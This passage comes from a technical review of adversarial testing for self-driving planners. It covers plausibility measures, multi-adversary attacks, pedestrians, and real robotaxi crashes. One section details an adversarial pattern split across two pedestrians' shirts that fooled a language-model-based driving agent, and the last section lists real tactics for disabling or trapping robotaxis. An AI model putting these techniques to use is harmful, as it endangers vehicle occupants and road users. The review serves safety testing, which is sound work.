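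The score also penalises crashes heavily. According to Cornelisse, collisions and departures from the road make up half of the total weight. Cornelisse took recorded trajectories without either problem, copied them 32 times and got a score of 0.82, the highest possible on those scenes. Adding one collision per road user to every future lowered the score to 0.57, although nothing else about the driving changed. A crash between the ego vehicle and one adversary would lower the score less, because it averages over road users, but would still lower it even if the events leading up to the crash were completely realistic.

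Labelling errors distort the score in the opposite direction. Cornelisse also scored an imaginary driver who copied the recorded humans exactly, except that it never crashed or left the road. This driver scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard, because the recordings contain false collisions that it did not reproduce.

The Sim Agents score is therefore useful for checking the traffic model before an attack begins and that bystanders drive normally, but it doesn't measure whether a particular attack is plausible. To judge that, a tester would need recordings in which one of the dangerous manoeuvres really happened, and could then count how often a second road user did what the partner does in the test. In the debris example, the second car brakes hard in 41% of the scenes in which the first one does, compared with 1% if the drivers were independent.

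### Likelihood under a learned traffic model

A learned traffic model can assign a probability to the attack itself, even if no recording contains anything like it. The model that Nie and colleagues turned into an attacker calculates the probability of the other actors' behaviour as

$$p=\prod_{t}\prod_{i}p(z_{i,t}\mid x_t)$$

where $z_{i,t}$ is the movement that actor $i$ makes at step $t$, and $x_t$ is everything that has happened in the scene so far. Within a step, the actors choose independently. Across steps they can influence each other. The model can therefore learn that a driver usually brakes after the car ahead has braked, and it can give a chain reaction a much higher probability than the same movements would have separately.

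The model can't account for causes that are missing from its input. If it has no information about debris, it treats two cars braking in the same step as a coincidence with a probability near 0.01%, when the true figure is 0.41%. STRIVE's plausibility penalty has a similar limit because it adds up a separate term for each car.

The estimates are also least reliable where testers most need them. The models learn from recordings with few dangerous manoeuvres and almost no crashes, so the probability they assign to an attack is largely an extrapolation. Errors grow with the number of adversaries. If a model overestimates the probability of each of two independent manoeuvres by a factor of ten, it will overestimate the probability of the pair by a factor of a hundred.

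Raw probabilities are also hard to interpret because they shrink as steps and actors are added. If an ordinary driver's movement has a probability of 0.5 at each of 16 steps, the whole sequence has a probability of about 0.000015. A tester should compare an attack's probability with those of ordinary scenes of the same length with the same number of actors, not with a fixed threshold.

### Natural crashes and unnatural ones

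A learned model of human driving can also constrain an adversary during training. In *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2023), Hao, Cui and colleagues first trained a network to imitate drivers recorded on a US highway and at a busy junction. They then used reinforcement learning to train one adversary. They rewarded it for approaching and hitting the vehicle under test, and gave it a second reward that shrank as its choices diverged from those of the imitation network.

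In 2,000 simulated runs, this adversary hit the vehicle under test 42.17% of the time, compared with 62.84% for a version without the second reward. It also hit other vehicles less often, in 5.79% of runs instead of 9.09%.

Hao and colleagues sorted the crashes into ten types by the direction of impact and labelled three of them counter-intuitive: impacts from behind at extremely high speed, T-shaped collisions, and collisions between the rear ends of two cars. The restrained adversary produced no crashes of these types, while the unrestrained one produced many. The restrained adversary produced fewer crashes in total, but it produced more natural ones if more than a third of the unrestrained adversary's crashes were counter-intuitive.

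The labels are open to dispute. A T-shaped collision is strange on a highway, where most of the published figures come from, but a driver who runs a red light at a junction can easily cause one. An impossible movement can also cause a natural type of crash. The restrained adversary accelerated at up to 6.25 m/s², three times the maximum in the simulator's ordinary traffic, and steered by up to 1.64 radians (94 degrees), further than a car's front wheels can turn. The simple limits are evidently still needed alongside a sophisticated measure of naturalness.

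For joint attacks, the main weakness of such labels is that they describe only the two vehicles that collide. If three cars encircle the ego vehicle and one rear-ends it at moderate speed, the crash counts as natural, however unlikely the encirclement was.

### Attacks that looked better but did less

The tests on Plan-R1 give the clearest evidence that per-actor measures can mislead. In the standard version of the attack, the traffic model generates the adversaries and bystanders together, so they can all respond to one another. Nie and colleagues compared this with three versions that combined adversarial and normal behaviour afterwards. The table gives Plan-R1's closed-loop score, the traffic's displacement error, and the share of movements that broke physical limits.

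| Traffic | Plan-R1's score | Displacement error | Movements beyond limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 75.86 | 1.04 | not given |
| Attack generated with the traffic | 71.71 | 1.55 | 1.08% |
| Attack swapped in directly | 75.50 | 1.42 | 0.98% |
| Bystanders reset to normal afterwards | 73.50 | 1.12 | 0.39% |
| Attack inserted into cautious traffic | 75.80 | 1.06 | 0.37% |

By the usual measures, all three alternatives look more realistic than the standard attack. Swapping the attack in directly lowered the displacement error from 1.55 to 1.42, but reduced Plan-R1's score by only 0.36 points, compared with 4.15 for the standard attack. Nie and colleagues attribute the lower errors to how much normal behaviour the alternatives preserve. A bystander that ignores an adversary stays close to its recorded path, as did the car that drove through the braking adversary in the earlier example.

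Resetting the bystanders is an exception. It still lowered Plan-R1's score by 2.36 points, with a displacement error barely above that of normal traffic, so an attack inserted afterwards isn't always harmless.

The comparison also can't establish that the standard attack is more plausible, because doing less damage doesn't make an attack less realistic. Collisions among the other actors would be better evidence, since they would show whether bystanders had failed to respond to the adversaries, but Nie and colleagues did not report them for these versions.

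They did report them in a comparison with older methods, which they adapted to run on the same traffic model. The strict versions penalised unrealistic behaviour more heavily.

| Attack | Displacement error | Leaving the road | Collisions among background actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial World Modeling | 1.55 | 0.280 | 0.081 |
| CAT, adapted | 2.46 | 0.380 | 0.147 |
| STRIVE, adapted | 3.47 | 0.381 | 0.148 |
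| CAT, adapted, strict | 1.45 | 0.359 | 0.145 |
| STRIVE, adapted, strict | 1.32 | 0.372 | 0.144 |
| KING, adapted, aggressive search | 5.06 | 0.579 | 0.258 |

The strict penalties reduced CAT's displacement error by 41% and STRIVE's by 62%, bringing both below the error of Adversarial World Modeling. They also left both methods with fewer movements beyond physical limits. But collisions among background actors hardly changed and remained nearly 80% more common than in Adversarial World Modeling. A tester who looked only at individual actors would therefore have ranked the attacks in the wrong order for these collisions.

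The older methods may be better than these figures indicate. Nie and colleagues describe their versions as adaptations, not strict reproductions, and the published version of STRIVE has a term that keeps the cars apart. The table also lacks a figure for normal traffic, so it is unclear how much of the 0.081 collision figure is due to the attack and how much the traffic model would produce anyway.

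In the closed-loop simulator, Nie and colleagues reject an adversary's movement if it jumps implausibly, leaves the map, hits a static object or overlaps with the ego vehicle in a way that looks like a simulation error. None of these checks covers a collision between two other actors. Adding a check for such collisions would be a simple way to make the closed-loop attacks more plausible.

### Ratings by human drivers

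People can notice implausible behaviour that no formula covers, such as a driver who seems to be waiting for someone. To test ScenGE, Liu and colleagues asked 30 licensed drivers to watch 40 videos in random order, five from each of the eight types of scene. The drivers gave 1,200 responses, with average ratings of 4.765 for plausibility and 4.934 for danger on a scale from 1 to 5.

These ratings are high but hard to interpret without a comparison. Liu and colleagues reported no ratings for recorded traffic or for scenes with a single adversary. The drivers might have rated ordinary traffic at 4.9, or given 4.7 to almost any tidy simulation. The researchers could have compared these scenes with single-adversary versions, because ScenGE creates a scene with one adversary before it adds the helpers.

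The scale leaves little room to detect differences, because recorded traffic could have scored at most 0.235 points higher. If every rating was a 4 or a 5, more than three quarters were 5s. The 1,200 responses are also not independent, so a few generous raters could have raised the average for every video.

The drivers may also not have been judging the joint behaviour. In a video of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, most viewers will watch the pedestrian and may never ask why a car in the next lane was level with the ego vehicle at that moment. People asked whether a scene is plausible may also consider whether it could happen, not how often it does. Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to be true but can make it seem more likely, a mistake that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. A scene with helpers could therefore get a higher rating than the same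 scene without them.

A better study would show drivers pairs of videos and ask which one came from a real recording. The recorded clips should show near misses. Otherwise, viewers could pick them out because nothing happens in them. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and with 1,200 independent answers, the share of correct answers would have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

The study should also include scenes in which the tester has shifted each helper's movements by a few seconds. Every car would drive exactly as before, but the cars' movements would no longer coincide at the critical moment. If drivers found these versions and the originals equally plausible, the ratings would not reflect coordination.

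## Pedestrians and vehicles together, in tests and in real crashes

The usual example of a useful joint attack has a pedestrian in it, yet most joint attacks move only cars. Pedestrians are awkward adversaries because physics hardly restrains them. A car's heading changes only as the car rolls, as the bicycle model describes:

$$\dot x=v\cos\theta,\qquad \dot y=v\sin\theta,\qquad \dot\theta=\frac{v}{L}\tan\delta$$

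Here $v$ is speed, $\theta$ is heading, $\delta$ is the steering angle and $L$ is the distance between the axles. A pedestrian can stop, turn round or step sideways within a pace, so the simplest physical bound is a top speed:

$$\lVert\dot p\rVert\le v_{\max}$$

This rules out very little. A person standing 1 metre from the ego vehicle's path can walk into it in 0.7 seconds, while an ego vehicle travelling at 15 m/s needs 2.4 seconds to stop if it reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². A search that chooses when the person sets off can therefore cause an unavoidable crash at almost any kerb without a second adversary. HIIT's *Generation of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a thesis in which Yuhang Yang did roughly this, using reinforcement learning to train a "suicidal pedestrian" to run into the car.

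Pedestrians also have no lanes, so a map is less useful for predicting where they will go next. They follow one another when crossing. Faria, Krause and Krause (2010), in *Collective Behavior in Road Crossing Pedestrians*, found that people were about 1.5 to 2.5 times as likely to start crossing if a neighbour had just done so. A test that treats two pedestrians as independent will underestimate how often the second steps out after the first.

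### How many attacks include pedestrians

Joint attacks usually alter only motor vehicles, though nobody seems to have made a systematic count. Examples include Wachi's attack, STARS, STRIVE, KING, MARL-OT, LLM-attacker, KG-ASG, the eight-car highway search by Feng's team and the lane-squeezing method of Wu and colleagues. The traffic model that Nie and colleagues turned into an attacker also has a vocabulary of movements for pedestrians, but the four additional two-adversary attacks they illustrate all use vehicles. Single-adversary methods often have the same gap, and *Adv-BMT* (2025) lists the lack of adversarial pedestrians and bicycles among its limitations.

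At least four methods can alter pedestrians and vehicles in the same scene. The earliest is from *Generating Adversarial Driving Scenarios in High-Fidelity Simulators* (2019), in which Abeysirigoonawardena, Shkurti and Dudek used Bayesian optimisation to find scenes that raised the risk of hitting simulated pedestrians and vehicles. They added those scenes to the training data of a vision-based driving policy, which then drove more safely. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) describes an attack of this type at an unprotected right turn. At each time step, the search sets the position and speed of one car and one pedestrian. It uses a statistical model to predict how close the ego vehicle will come to them, and selects the move with the greatest expected improvement.

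*EpiTESTER* (2023) also searches over a pedestrian and a car, but it sets only how the car starts. The simulator then drives the car and avoids collisions where it can, so the search can't keep the car in an awkward place when the pedestrian moves.

ScenGE, whose closed-road trials included a hidden pedestrian, assigns fixed roles to pedestrians and vehicles. Liu and colleagues allow the main adversary to be any type of road user, but every helper is a vehicle, so a second pedestrian cannot join the attack. TeraSim is the most flexible of the four, but it triggers each road user's mistakes separately and does not coordinate them towards a shared goal.

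### Stress testing at a crosswalk

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019; first presented in 2018) describes the first well-known test to control more than one pedestrian. Adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely way a system can fail, had already found failures in aircraft collision-avoidance software. Koren and colleagues applied it to a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph (11 m/s), with one or two pedestrians and no other traffic.

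At every step, the search picks each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian. It pays a price for unusual choices:

$$r_t=-\log\big(1+M(a_t)\big),\qquad M(a)=\sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

The vector $a$ holds all the choices for that step, $\mu$ holds their expected values (no acceleration and no error), and $\Sigma$ sets how much each normally varies. The search loses at least 10,000 points if the run ends without a collision, so it looks first for a crash and then for a more ordinary way to cause it.

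The driver under test was a version of the Intelligent Driver Model that reacted only to the closest pedestrian already in the road. The table compares two search methods. A reward closer to zero means a more likely failure.

| Pedestrians at the start | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, reinforcement learning | Best reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m from the centre of the car's lane | 491 million | 0.8 million | −62 |
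| One, 4 m from the centre | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two, on opposite sides | 1,610 million | 1 million | −52 |

Compared with the first scene, adding a second pedestrian more than tripled the work for tree search but increased it by only a quarter for reinforcement learning. This fits the later results on cars, where the work added by extra adversaries depended heavily on the search method.

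In the two-pedestrian scene, the car hit only the pedestrian who had started farther away. The other turned slightly and then walked on almost undisturbed. Koren and colleagues say this early turn left the pedestrian who was hit closer to the car, but they didn't test whether the collision depended on it. They also didn't test that pedestrian alone, so the failure may be likelier simply because that pedestrian was a better choice of attacker.

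The reward penalizes a second pedestrian's strange behaviour too lightly, which matters for joint attacks. If each of two pedestrians makes a move with $M=10$, the first lowers the reward by 2.40 points and the second by only another 0.32, because the square root and the logarithm both slow the growth of the total penalty. Yet the Gaussian model behind the formula treats the two moves as equally improbable. It also treats the pedestrians as independent, so it can't reduce the penalty when one follows the other.

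Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for the collisions in the first and third scenes. They identified a fault in the car only in the second scene, which had one pedestrian. The car ignored people approaching the crosswalk until they had left the kerb. They proposed limiting the search to collisions for which the car was responsible, and *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) used the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to do this. As that paper describes the method, the search can also control other cars and the slipperiness of the road. According to *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026), researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to driving policies trained by deep reinforcement learning, and to autonomous ferries.

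### Pedestrians who behave like people

If physical limits can't keep a simulated pedestrian plausible, a model of human behaviour is needed. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) trains a simulated pedestrian with imperfect perception and limits on how often it can make decisions and how it can move. This pedestrian matches ten documented features of how people cross roads, including how they adapt partway across, and collides with cars less often than the default pedestrian in CARLA.

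A tester can use such a model in an attack without changing its behaviour. For each of a set of simulated individuals, *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control* (2026) searches only for the car's most dangerous arrival time, between 6 and 18 seconds. It keeps cases in which one road user reaches the conflict point less than 1.5 seconds after the other leaves it. A tester could apply the same idea to a joint attack by searching over when a van stops and when a pedestrian arrives, then letting both behave normally.

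Real pedestrians also help prevent crashes. Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, trained simulated pedestrians and vehicles on recorded near misses and ran more than 198,000 encounters between them. The simulated pedestrians gave way more often when the vehicle was closer or faster. An adversarial pedestrian that never gives way makes the planner look worse than it would on a real road.

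In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026) trained a car alongside 12 pedestrians, each with a hidden tendency to jaywalk. None of the pedestrians was trying to cause a crash, but the car still collided in 14% of runs, and the best rule-based driver collided in 33%.

A single pedestrian crossing at the right moment can already separate good planners from bad ones. *AETHER* (2026) sent a pedestrian or a rider across the road when the car was between 0.5 and 6 seconds away, using only scenes that the planner drove safely without the crossing. Three end-to-end planners (UniAD, TransFuser and GaussianFusion) collided only at the two shortest times. A fourth, VAD, hit half of the people who crossed 2 seconds ahead of it and some who crossed 4 seconds ahead. The test covered at most four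 scenes per planner, but its fixed grid of timings is a good base for measuring pair gain. Repeating it with a car in the next lane would show how much the second road user changes the timing at which each planner fails.

### One pedestrian against two

The sharpest contrast between one pedestrian and two comes from an attack on perception. In *Dynamic Deception* (February 2026), Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues hid a pattern inside a picture of a red flower so that driving software would mistake it for a stop sign. One T-shirt is too small for the pattern to work well, so they printed half on each of two shirts and placed one pedestrian slightly behind the other so that the halves lined up in the car's camera. The pair walked along the pavement at the car's speed, which kept the pattern in view.

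The test car used SimLingo, a system built on a language model. It was the only one of 27 driving agents that reliably obeyed stop signs. The table shows how often it came to a full stop for a sign that wasn't there.

| Pedestrians walking beside the car | Full stops in 10 runs |
|---|---|
| One, full pattern | 0 |
| Two, plain shirts | 1 |
| Two, left half only | 3 |
| Two, right half only | 2 |
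| Two, both halves | 5 |
| Two, ordinary flower picture in halves | 3 |

When the pedestrians stood still, the car never stopped, whatever they wore. With one walking pedestrian wearing the full pattern, SimLingo's output mentioned stop signs more often than pedestrians, but not persistently enough to stop the car.

Five stops against none is unlikely to be chance (a two-sided Fisher's exact test gives $p=0.03$). Whether the hidden pattern caused the stops is less clear. Five stops against one for the pair in plain shirts gives $p=0.14$, and the ordinary flower picture produced three stops. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues acknowledge that the car slowed down simply because pedestrians were present, which made a full stop easier to trigger. The result therefore supports the claim that two people can cause a failure that one cannot, but leaves some doubt about the mechanism. The failure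 was also an unnecessary stop, not a crash, and the planner acted consistently with its perception output.

Nie and colleagues tested planners on crossing pedestrians. Their InterPlan-LongTail benchmark has ten scenes of each of eight types, and every scene contains at least one jaywalker. In one type, two pedestrians cross in sequence, so a planner that sets off after the first may encounter the second. Plan-R1 scored 25.18 on this type, its lowest score of the eight. Training against adversarial traffic raised this to only 26.12, while its scores on the three types with a close jaywalker on a straight road rose from 33.30 to between 41 and 42.

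The two-pedestrian scenes are hard for Plan-R1, but the scores don't show that the second pedestrian is the reason. Nie and colleagues have no matching scenes with the second pedestrian removed, and they placed the pedestrians by a fixed specification instead of searching for the worst timing. Attacks by cars don't seem to repair the weakness, but with ten scenes per type, the gain of 0.94 points is less than the effect of one scene changing from complete failure to a perfect score. Plan-R1's next-lowest type scored only 1.65 points higher, at 26.83.

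### The San Francisco crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan beside it set off from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. According to Cruise's account later that month, she walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which braked and steered right but struck her at about 19 mph (30 km/h).

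The robotaxi stopped, then moved again and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise said in a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, that its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull out of traffic. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change this behaviour.

The first impact has the structure that supporters of joint attacks describe, although nobody coordinated it. The woman would have been standing outside the robotaxi's lane if not for the Nissan, which would have been harmless had she not been there. Yet AdvSim, KING and other attacks that forbid collisions among the other road users could not have generated this crash.

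Whether the planner could have avoided the impact depends on how far back the analysis starts. There was almost no time to brake once the Nissan had thrown the woman sideways, but a few seconds earlier she was stranded in the next lane with a car driving towards her. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, argued in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that such vehicles need to recognise and respond to accidents developing nearby.

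The dragging is a simpler case. The engineering firm Exponent, in a review published with Cruise's legal investigation in January 2024, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would have checked before driving on. This failure was avoidable whether or not the first one was, but a simulation that ends at the moment of contact cannot find it.

### How common such combinations are

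Crash statistics suggest that such combinations are uncommon but occur regularly. The 2018 figures cited by Feng's team imply that about 8.5% of US traffic deaths occurred in crashes with three or more vehicles. According to NHTSA's annual fact sheets, roughly nine in ten pedestrian deaths have occurred in single-vehicle crashes. With 7,314 pedestrians killed in 2023, the remaining tenth would be around 700 deaths a year in crashes involving a pedestrian and at least two vehicles.

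Neither figure measures how often a second road user was necessary. Some of those 700 or so would have died from the first impact alone. The statistics also leave out parked vehicles that hid a pedestrian, which could make the count too low.

That last case has happened to a robotaxi. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This comparison covers only the response after the child appeared. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, including before the child appeared, given the school, the hour and the children nearby.

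The double-parked SUV and the running child were both there because of school drop-off, so the two were not independent. Other crashes with many parties provide no evidence about the planner. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stationary vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was waiting in the queue, so no choice of path or speed would have helped it.

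For accidental combinations, a test should require that the road users could have behaved this way without knowing the planner's intentions, and that the combination happens often enough to matter for the fleet. A human driver would probably never see a combination that occurs once in 10 million miles, but a fleet covering 2 million miles a week would meet it about every five weeks.

### People who block robotaxis on purpose

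Some people coordinate against robotaxis. In 2023 activists in San Francisco disabled them by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. In February 2024 a crowd in the city's Chinatown surrounded a Waymo car, broke its windows and set it on fire. Later that year two men blocked another Waymo by standing in front of it while they asked the passenger for her phone number.

How often such behaviour appears in recorded traffic is a poor guide here, because people choose their targets and copy what works. A test for deliberate obstruction should cover what a few people could do with ordinary effort. By that standard, the two walkers in matching shirts are plausible, although almost nobody would produce that attack by accident. A pair of cars boxing in a robotaxi at low speed is also plausible.

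The definition of failure has to change as well. Two people standing in front of a car can stop any law-abiding driver, so lost progress shouldn't count against the planner. Driving into them or swerving onto a pavement to escape should still count as failures. The progress rule in a nuPlan-style score can wrongly give a planner zero for staying put, even if that was the only safe choice.

A tester therefore needs to state which kind of combination an attack represents before running it. Otherwise, the tester could report a failure that required deliberate coordination between road users as an ordinary traffic accident.
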